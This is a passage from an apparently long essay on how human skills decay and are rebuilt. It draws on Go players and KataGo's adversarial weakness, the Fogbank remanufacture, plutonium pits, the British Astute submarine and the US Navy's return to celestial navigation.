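| Copy trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New engine with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

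The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Tseng's team built the new engine to test Wu's idea that KataGo's type of network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. The new engine used a vision transformer instead and had the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause.

The repairs helped. After nine rounds of attack and defence, one new attacker won 81 per cent of its games when the defender ran 512 steps of search, but only 4 per cent when it ran 4,096. Training against any one attack took little compute, but the protection did not carry over to the next variation, and one attacker found a weakness in the December 2023 version that did not involve rings. These results stop in mid-2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

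People see little difference between the variations and find them all about equally easy to handle. A player who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the others, whereas the engine needed new examples each time. So although human experts failed to find this flaw, they were still better than the engine at telling when it had come back.

### Why Go may be unusual

Bainbridge thought knowledge depends on use and feedback, and Go players get plenty of both. They choose every tournament move without help. Afterwards the engine shows them where they went wrong, and they can compare its answer with the one they worked out themselves. AccComp's accountants could not make that comparison.

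Players could keep practising because nobody needed engines to play in their place. People play Go for enjoyment, and leading professionals earn more than $100,000 in prize money because audiences want to watch people compete. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* has 31,559 games in its database that human players played against each other after engines surpassed them, and reports that Lee Sedol's defeat and the new learning tools benefited the game.

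Players also find out fairly soon whether they have learned anything, because each game has a winner and tournaments don't allow engines. But contributors to the LessWrong discussion say that online Go servers rarely punish players for using AI, and one had seen teachers at Chinese Go schools let pupils use it in practice games. Another pointed out that an engine's move can seem obvious once you have seen it, even if you wouldn't have found it yourself. Pupils who use engines this way may feel that they are improving when they aren't, but these are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion had measured the pupils' skill.

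The Korea Baduk Association official told 세계일보 that professionals no longer gather to study as they used to, and that a long-established study group had declined. If everyone learns from the same few engines, players may come to share the engines' blind spots. They do not seem to have picked up the engines' blind spot for rings of stones, which even amateurs still judge correctly.

Chess players are in much the same position as Go players, and so are athletes, whose audiences also pay to see people perform. Musicians have paying audiences too, but their performances don't produce a clear result. Among jobs that produce something other than a performance, surgery is fairly similar to Go where surgeons still operate by hand and learn within weeks how most patients fared. A radiologist who grades a mammogram before seeing the software's reading, as Pesapane recommends, is practising rather like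 a Go player, provided that she later learns from the biopsy whether she or the software was right. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on every polyp she removes but seldom hears about the ones she missed.

Accountants and programmers have less protection than Go players against losing their skills, because clients and users usually don't care whether a person did the work as long as the accounts are correct and the software works. An employer who wants staff to keep their skills would have to pay them to practise, as airlines pay for simulator time. An AI system could make that practice more useful by showing staff its answer after they finish theirs.

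## Fogbank, a weapons material that could not be remade from its records

Go players kept their skill partly because they never stopped playing. In the American nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, a factory stopped making a material called Fogbank in about 1989, and most of the people who had made it retired or left. A decade later the government needed more. The case tests the rebuilding premise because an organisation had to recover an ability after a complete break. It can't show whether automation erodes skill, because no machine had taken over the work.

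### What is publicly known

Fogbank is the code name for a weapons material whose composition is secret. In 2007 Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, told a Senate subcommittee that it was an "interstage material". It presumably sits between the two stages of a thermonuclear warhead, a fission stage and the fusion stage it sets off.

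Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK* (2008), by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, collects remarks like this one. Lewis infers that Fogbank is an aerogel, an extremely light solid. He also links it to a flammable solvent used in a building at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers evacuated that building three times in March 2006 after alarms went off. Nobody outside the programme can check the chemistry, so the explanation of what went wrong depends on the weapons laboratories' account.

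### Why the government needed it again

Y-12 made Fogbank until the last American warheads that used it were complete. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the factory, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small amounts for testing. In 2000 the NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a warhead on the Navy's submarine missiles, so that it would last another 20 to 30 years. The work required new Fogbank.

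The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had left.

The NNSA knew this in 2000 and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. It carried out none of these plans in full. The factory, the first new one at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed on a smaller scale than planned.

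The NNSA dropped the substitute almost at once. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time could not show that another material would behave the same way. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

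| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New factory starts work | March 2005 | About a year late |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Postponed to April 2009 |

In March 2007, after engineers had settled on a tentative process, tests of the final batches showed that the material was unusable. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority at its laboratories and factories, but the agency still missed its September deadline. It was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008.

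Delivery to the Navy may have missed even the postponed date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) cites a *Los Angeles Times* report from late May 2009 that the Navy had still not received any refurbished warheads, three months after the NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first one into the stockpile.

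### What the delay cost

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for developing the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million, slightly more than the production fix, kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* wrongly presents the whole $69 million as the cost of rediscovering how to make Fogbank.

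The whole overrun was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. The Navy could tolerate a slow recovery because the old warheads stayed in service, although it had to replace some of their ageing parts.

The time the rebuilding took is harder to judge. The NNSA had estimated that perfecting the process would take two years in the new factory. The factory opened in about spring 2006 and produced good material by spring 2008, so the estimate was roughly right. GAO points out that the warhead was late because the factory was late, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the agency's management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of a trained workforce. Better managers would probably have avoided most of the delay, but they would still have needed the two years.

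### The missing impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the nuclear parts of the W76, published an explanation in 2009 under the title "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The pseudonymous blogger Chemjobber (2011), in *Irreproducible chemistry results and unknowable secrets*, quotes its main passages without the names of the chemicals, which are secret. The old process worked like this:

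1. One of the ingredients arrived at the factory containing a small amount of a certain chemical.
2. When workers purified the ingredient, that chemical reacted and formed an impurity.
3. Enough of this impurity gave the Fogbank a slightly different fine structure.
4. Later steps in production depended on that structure, although nobody had recognised this.

The new factory cleaned the ingredient more thoroughly, which left too little of the chemical to form the impurity. As a result, the structure came out differently and the final product failed.

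Purity was usually a reasonable proxy for a good product, since cleaner ingredients tend to give better results. The original specification therefore set a maximum for the chemical and for the impurity, but no minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit was 50 parts per million, the old factory typically had 30, and the product needed at least 20. A new factory that got down to 5 would meet the specification by a wider margin than the old one, but all its output would be useless.

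Purity failed as a proxy outside its usual range, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Modern equipment raised purity above the levels the original makers had reached, without anyone having to game the figure or even try hard to improve it.

The repair was simple once the laboratory understood the cause. Workers now add the chemical as a separate step and control the amount of impurity and the structure it produces.

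### Who found the fault

People found the failure by testing the product, not from the specification. That counts against the recognition premise, because the tests did not depend on anyone who remembered the old factory. Finding the cause took chemists, but they had just spent a year failing to make Fogbank, and presumably few of them had made it in the 1980s.

When staff checked the old records, they found that impurity levels in the new material were in some cases much lower than before. The development records also showed that the later production steps had relied on the structure the impurity created. These records had survived for some 20 years, but until the batches failed, nobody had a reason to worry about an impurity level that was well inside its limit.

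The NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank. In its answers to frequently asked questions, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex process, made worse by the retirement of experienced staff. GAO, by contrast, found that the agency had "lost knowledge." Los Alamos's account suggests that both are partly right, because the surviving instructions were incomplete from the beginning.

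### Knowledge that nobody had

According to Los Alamos, the original process depended on the impurity "unknowingly". The old workers lacked even tacit knowledge of its role, so they could not have passed that knowledge on by working beside their successors for years. Their process worked, but it would have failed if a supplier or an engineer had made the ingredient cleaner.

If the original team had still been at work when that happened, they could have compared a bad batch with last month's good one and asked what had changed. They might have found the cause in weeks. The new team had no recent good batch of its own and had changed the building, the equipment and the staff all at once, so it had far more possible causes to check. A break in production therefore makes faults harder to trace, even when the people who leave take no secret with them.

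Chemists have met the same problem outside weapons factories. A reader's comment on Chemjobber lists several reactions that depend on something missing from the written recipe, including one that needed traces of palladium in a carbonate salt. The chemists who discovered that reaction reported in 2003 that they could join certain molecules without a metal catalyst. They were skilled, still worked in the same laboratory and had published their method in full, but they found only two years later that the salt they had bought contained palladium at about 50 parts per billion.

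*You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes a Los Alamos team that films technical interviews with experts before they retire. These interviews should help preserve knowledge that people have but never wrote down. They could not have saved Fogbank, because experts in 1989 would have told an interviewer that the impurity had to stay below its limit. Samples of the ingredients, and measurements of things that nobody yet thought important, would have been more useful.

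The new process could still have gaps of this kind. The NNSA says that the new Fogbank meets its design requirements and is as good as the old, if not better. But the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, so the agency could not explode a refurbished warhead to see whether it worked. The Navy had chosen Fogbank over a substitute because of its record in those tests, but another factory had made the tested material in a different way. The new material has to pass the production steps that exposed the first fault, and computer models have improved, but these checks are less direct than the explosion that the requirements stand in for.

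### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995, five years before the W76 programme began, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that losses like this could affect the whole craft of weapons design, because designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as on equations and drawings. No computer program of the time could model a nuclear explosion exactly, so designers had to judge when a program's answer was close enough, and they learned to do this by comparing predictions with test results. If designing stopped and no new generation learned the craft, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than to copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on testing could cause some of this loss even without disarmament.

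Some of their evidence comes from how nuclear weapons spread to other countries. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The first American bomb took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet one took four years from the end of the war, and the British one took more than five from the decision to build it. If written information were enough to build a bomb, the later programmes should have been quicker.

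That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain and the Soviet Union were short of more than knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. The Manhattan Project had nearly unlimited funds, while Britain and the Soviet Union were recovering from a war. They spent much of their time building reactors and plants to make the explosive material, and might have taken as long even if Fuchs had taught them in person.

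An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that a basic bomb design needs less inherited skill than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. Within about three years they produced a design that the laboratory thought would work. But they never built it, and Fogbank's problems came in manufacturing.

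The laboratories also adapted after 1992 by keeping designers at work maintaining old warheads, with better computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation claims that Americans know more about their warheads now than they did when they were testing them. GAO's audit gives that some support. In 2000, the laboratories could not use their models to show that a substitute for Fogbank would work, but by 2007 the models gave much more confidence. However, designers learned to trust such models partly by checking them against old tests, so the improvement doesn't prove that tacit judgement has become unnecessary.

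People on several sides also had reasons to exaggerate or play down the loss. D'Agostino, who was promoting a new warhead that would do without Fogbank, told a House subcommittee in March 2007 that in his ideal world he would not have to make the material at all. Nukewatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, writes in *Curating the Stockpile* that supporters of new warheads used the Fogbank trouble to argue that old ones could not be maintained. Nukewatch concludes instead that the agency only had to give the work some priority. That makes it sound too easy, since the Code Blue was a priority effort and failed at first, but the agency succeeded within about a year of declaring it.

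Fogbank fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of reinvention quite well, because the second team had to discover for itself why the process worked. But it had advantages the first team lacked, including the records, the pilot plant and the certainty that the material could be made. Its workers ended up understanding the process better than the original makers had.

### Making plutonium pits again

The United States has also had to relearn how to make pits, the plutonium cores that start the explosion in a warhead. Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made them in large numbers until 1989, when production stopped after a federal raid over environmental violations. The government gave the job to Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1996. Eleven years later, the laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) reported that Los Alamos was producing "war-reserve" pits, those fit for the stockpile.

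Los Alamos made about 30 plutonium pits for the W88 and then stopped. In 2013 it paused most work in its plutonium building because of safety lapses. The NNSA did not certify the first pit of its current programme, for a new warhead called the W87-1, until October 2024. That was 35 years after Rocky Flats closed and about 13 years after Los Alamos stopped making W88 pits.

The gap is a poor measure of how long the skill took to recover. Los Alamos had handled plutonium continuously since the 1940s and made research pits even when it was making none for the stockpile, so the break was never complete, as it was at Y-12. For much of the period, the government also did not want many new pits. Still, the long interval between the two certified runs suggests that a recovered ability, like the original, needs regular work to keep it going.

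Making pits in quantity will take longer. A federal law calls for 80 a year by 2030, and the NNSA has told Congress that it will miss that date. It plans to make most of them in a converted building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2021 it estimated that the building would cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and be ready between 2032 and 2035. By its 2025 budget request, the cost estimate had risen to between $18 billion and $25 billion. Most of that pays for construction, security and equipment for handling plutonium safely, rather than for recovering lost skills. But the NNSA will also have to train hundreds of workers who have never made a pit, and most of the people who can teach them are at Los Alamos, where they also have to make pits.

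## British submarine design and US Navy celestial navigation

Some skills come back quickly after a lapse and others very slowly. In the 1990s Britain let much of its ability to design nuclear submarines lapse, and it then needed 13 years and the help of an American company to deliver its next one. At about the same time the US Navy cut lessons in navigating by the stars, and in 2015 its academy brought the subject back with three hours of classroom teaching. AI played no part in either case. Satellites replaced the navigators, and the submarine designers ran out of work because the Cold War ended, not because a machine replaced them.

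### A buyer that could judge what it bought

Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, entered service in 1963. Over the next three decades the country developed five classes and built 26 boats, almost all at the Barrow shipyard in north-west England. The first boat of a new class arrived every eight to ten years, so designers could usually move from one project to the next.

The Ministry of Defence did much of the early design itself, with hundreds of its own engineers and naval architects. It also kept about 50 people at Barrow to check that the yard built what the design specified. RAND, an American research institute, describes this arrangement in *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study the ministry commissioned. RAND calls such a buyer an "intelligent customer", one that understands the consequences of its decisions and so can judge what a supplier is offering, and uses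 "informed customer" for one that knows how a project is going. The ministry was losing both abilities when it ordered its next submarine, the Astute.

After the Berlin Wall fell, the government dropped plans for an ambitious new attack submarine and asked for a cheaper one based on existing boats. Ministers also wanted private companies to take over work that officials had done. The ministry closed the organisation that oversaw construction at Barrow, leaving four staff there, and called its new approach "eyes on, hands off". Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The remaining designers had to divide their time between Astute and two types of surface ship.

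### The Astute contract

In March 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi to design the submarine and build the first three. The company had never designed a submarine. It had bought the Barrow yard during the competition, but the yard had its own bid, so GEC kept the two teams apart. When the yard's staff saw the details of the winning bid, they realised GEC's team had underestimated the job.

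Experienced people saw the problem while the price still looked attractive, which supports the recognition premise. The ministry didn't need expertise to see a warning, because the agreed price was below its own estimate. But an election was close, and fear that a new government would cancel the submarine added to the pressure to sign.

The two sides had assumed that only four of the 13 major systems would need new designs, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. They also expected three-dimensional design software to save labour, but it added cost because it needed extensive adaptation for something as densely packed as a submarine, and few British designers knew how to use it.

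The ministry tied its payments to the amount of pipe, cable and ventilation ducting that the yard had installed. Installed pipe is a fair proxy for progress when the design is finished, but very little of Astute's design was finished. The yard put in pipes early to earn the payments, then had to rip some of them out when the drawings were ready. As a hypothetical example, if the yard installed ten kilometres of pipe and later removed three, the payment record would show ten kilometres of progress on a submarine that had seven, and the yard would still have to reinstall the other three.

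In August 2002, more than five years after signing the contract, the ministry established that the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. Experienced staff at the yard would probably have noticed sooner that workers were building ahead of the drawings, but an auditor with a list of finished drawings and their due dates might have too. For several years the project had no full master plan and no working system for tracking progress, so the lack of records may have mattered as much as the lack of experienced staff.

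RAND doubts that officials could have done much even if they had known about the problems. The contract gave GEC authority over the design, and the ministry feared that it would have to pay for any change it demanded.

### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry turned for help to Electric Boat, one of the two American yards that design and build nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the project, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest working from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and helped to write a master schedule. They also taught the Barrow workers to fit equipment into hull sections while these stood on end. One Electric Boat employee later ran the whole project at Barrow.

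The new drawings also caused problems. Barrow's craftsmen had always worked from drawings with little detail and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what they showed. The new ones replaced some of this tacit knowledge with step-by-step instructions. The workers needed time to learn to follow them, and the designers had to adapt the drawings to the workers.

Barrow had also not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17. In September 2007, three months after Astute's launch, an oil pump failure left two of its turbine generators running metal on metal. Dockyard staff in Plymouth, who maintained the existing submarines, had experience that might have prevented some of the problems, but they worked for a different company and nobody brought them in.

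In 2009 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, estimated that the contract was £1.35 billion (53 per cent) over its original price and that the first boat, Astute, was 57 months late. Astute joined the Royal Navy in August 2010, 13 years after the contract. That overstates the time it took to rebuild the skill, since an attack submarine based on earlier designs normally takes about ten years. The delay of nearly five years is a better measure, though it also had other causes.

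Several of those causes had nothing to do with lost skill. Inflation was higher than the contract assumed. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The contract's reserve for unexpected problems was about 5 per cent, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent normal for complex projects. RAND also drew heavily on interviews with people who had managed the programme, for whom a long gap in orders is a more comfortable explanation than poor management. Its researchers concede that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the gap from that of the other causes.

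### Keeping a team or rebuilding one

While the project was still in trouble, the ministry asked how to avoid a repeat. RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005) estimated that Britain needed a permanent core of about 200 submarine designers, engineers and draughtsmen, at perhaps £15 million a year. Designing a new class of missile submarine would take about 750 people at its peak, but the rest could come from surface-ship projects or outside the industry. The core matters because it takes 10 to 15 years to develop people who can lead a submarine design, and those who leave for other careers seldom return.

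The study doesn't estimate the cost of rebuilding the team, but Astute's overrun gives a rough comparison. The first Astute was then planned for 16 years after the first Vanguard, the previous class. Paying the core for all 16 years would have cost £240 million, about 18 per cent of the later overrun. Keeping the core would therefore have been cheaper if lost design skill caused more than about a fifth of that overrun, which seems likely. However, the two sums are in the prices of different years, and some of the 200 would have spent part of the time on real projects.

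Keeping people who can judge the work costs even less. The core would cost about £75,000 per person a year, and at that rate the 46 posts the ministry cut at Barrow would have cost about £3.5 million a year. But the ministry's experts had learned from a steady run of new submarines, and their skills would also have declined during ten years with none to oversee.

The United States studied the same choice before its own gap began. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) compared keeping more designers than the yards needed with letting the teams shrink and rebuilding them later, and projected that keeping them would be cheaper. The cheapest plan kept at least 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat and 1,050 at Newport News, the other yard, including those with ordinary work to do. These projections vary by a few hundred people either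 way with the size and start date of the next design. American submarine designs typically take two to three times as many people as British ones.

The researchers preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design five years early and spreading it over 20 years instead of 15. That might cost less than any plan for keeping surplus staff, but the design could be out of date by the time the first boat was launched.

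Surplus designers also need something useful to do. They can improve an existing class, but that work mostly involves electronics and weapons and rarely the hull. They can design submarines that nobody intends to build, as Germany often does, but this usually occupies only 25 to 50 people, and they never find out whether their ideas would have worked. A profession that kept staff in practice while AI did the real work would have the same difficulty.

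Writing lessons down costs much less. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that submarine programmes document past lessons, good and bad, and use them in later work, because design and management skills otherwise atrophy between programmes. But readers still need enough experience to know which lessons apply.

The Barrow shipyard still needs to rebuild its capacity. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the government wants Britain to build a new submarine every 18 months. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said the yard would need significant investment in people as well as buildings.

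### Navigating by the stars

A navigator at sea can find her position with a sextant, which measures the angle between a star and the horizon. If the star is 60 degrees above the horizon, the ship is somewhere on a circle 1,800 nautical miles from the point on the Earth directly beneath the star. A printed almanac gives that point for any moment of the year. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross. These are usually so far apart that the navigator can easily tell which is right.

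GPS, the American military's satellite system, gives a ship's position immediately and far more precisely than celestial navigation, and the Navy gradually stopped teaching the older method. Accounts of the dates differ. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) says that the Naval Academy ended its courses in 1998, and a local newspaper reported that June that "old salts" were objecting. According to the U.S. Navy, the Academy removed the subject in 2006, and the programme for training officers at civilian universities dropped it in 2000. The Academy may have cut most of the teaching in 1998 and the rest in 2006.

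Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011, so the skill's most direct users went without training for about five years. The Naval Academy resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015 because of fears that an enemy could attack GPS or ships' computers. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, deputy head of the Academy's navigation department, said the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup".

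The Academy brought back only three hours on the principles of celestial navigation, taught to third-year students within a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, says the syllabus omits a celestial navigator's core work, beginning with the sextant. Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* mentions homework and tests on the classroom material. None of these accounts mentions a test of whether graduates could find a ship's position at sea, so the Academy's quick return to teaching the subject is weaker evidence of how fast the skill itself returns.

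Restoring even that much was easier because other people still knew the subject. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) reports that the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it. One of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared his materials with the Navy. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped its full course about ten years earlier, but its cadets still learned some theory and used sextants on a sailing ship. But an 88-year-old named Carraway told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

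### Skills that can safely go

There is a good case that the Navy was right to stop teaching celestial navigation. GPS is more accurate, works through cloud and leaves officers time to learn other things. The Navy sailed for years without teaching it to new officers, and when it decided to resume, it could borrow the course. Warships also carry a backup that doesn't depend on officers having this skill. Their inertial systems calculate position from the ship's own movements, without an outside signal.

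Michigan Public (2016) reports that at least one Navy ship had run aground in the previous decade partly because of problems with its electronic navigation. A sextant probably wouldn't have prevented the grounding. A star sight is usually accurate only to about a mile, and ships run aground near land, where landmarks and radar are more useful.

The best argument for keeping celestial navigation is that GPS can be wrong without seeming so. An officer who loses the signal knows she needs another method, but if an enemy sends a false signal that shows her ship ten miles from its true position, the display may look normal. Tisch said it was good practice to check one navigation system against another, and an enemy can't interfere with the stars. An inertial system could also expose the false signal, but its errors grow over time unless something corrects it.

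A skill is therefore safer to drop when the machine's failures are obvious, something else can take over, and nobody needs the skill to check the machine. Changing gears by hand meets all three conditions. Celestial navigation mostly meets them, and three hours per student is little time to spend guarding against the remaining risk. Submarine design did not meet them, because the ministry still needed the skill to judge what its contractor was building.

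### Why the two recoveries differed

| Condition | Celestial navigation | Submarine design |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Textbooks and almanacs set out each step | Older drawings, with much of the method left to experience |
| Surviving teachers | The Merchant Marine Academy | Electric Boat, in another country |
| Checking an answer | Within minutes, against GPS or a known position | Years later, in sea trials |
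| People needed | One | Hundreds of designers, about 3,000 yard workers and many suppliers |
| Time available | Years, while GPS kept working | Several years, while older submarines stayed in service |

If everyone who used a skill handed it to AI at about the same time, and no outside teacher remained, the written procedures would survive, and AI systems might write better ones. But the surviving procedures would describe the work as it was when people stopped doing it. Celestial navigation has hardly changed, so an old textbook still works with a current almanac. If AI had spent 20 years changing how a job was done, the old manuals might be of little use, much as Fogbank's surviving records left out what the new factory most needed to know.

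The loss of outside teachers would be the biggest change. Electric Boat could help with Astute because the United States had been designing its Virginia class while Britain paused. Britain had relied on American help before, when it used an American reactor in Dreadnought. But RAND warned in 2005 that working together would keep both countries' designers in practice only if their programmes were at different stages, which they weren't at the time. By 2007 the United States also had no new nuclear submarine to design, for the first time. If Astute's problems had surfaced several years later, the Americans might have had fewer experienced people to send.

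In a profession that had adopted AI everywhere, the teacher might have to be an AI system. That could work well for a skill people had simply forgotten, but less well if they wanted the skill to check that same system, because they might learn its mistakes too. A different system might help, since Go players learned of KataGo's blind spot from a rival program trained to beat it. A profession could also pay one school or company to keep working without AI. The Navy benefited from such a school without planning to, but a profession may end up with none if everyone expects somebody else to provide one.

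Immediate feedback would still help, because it depends on the task and not on whether anyone else knows how to do it. A student with a sextant can teach herself by trial and error on a dock whose position she knows. Submarine designers can't learn this way, because if a new class arrives every ten years, an engineer sees about four in a 40-year career.

A large team's skills would be harder to rebuild than a lone navigator's. The core team RAND describes includes specialists in structures, noise, radiation shielding, welding and more than a dozen other fields, and each depends on the others being competent. If many professions had to relearn their work at once, they would also compete for the same recruits. But AI would probably still do most of the job well, so a small group could concentrate on the part that had gone wrong.

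How much time people had to relearn the work would depend on whether the AI was still good enough to use in the meantime. Britain could wait for Astute because older submarines kept sailing, and the US Navy could wait because GPS kept working. A hospital could also wait if its software had become slightly worse at reading scans, but not if it had become dangerous. People would have less time if the problem went unnoticed at first, as it did at Barrow for more than five years.
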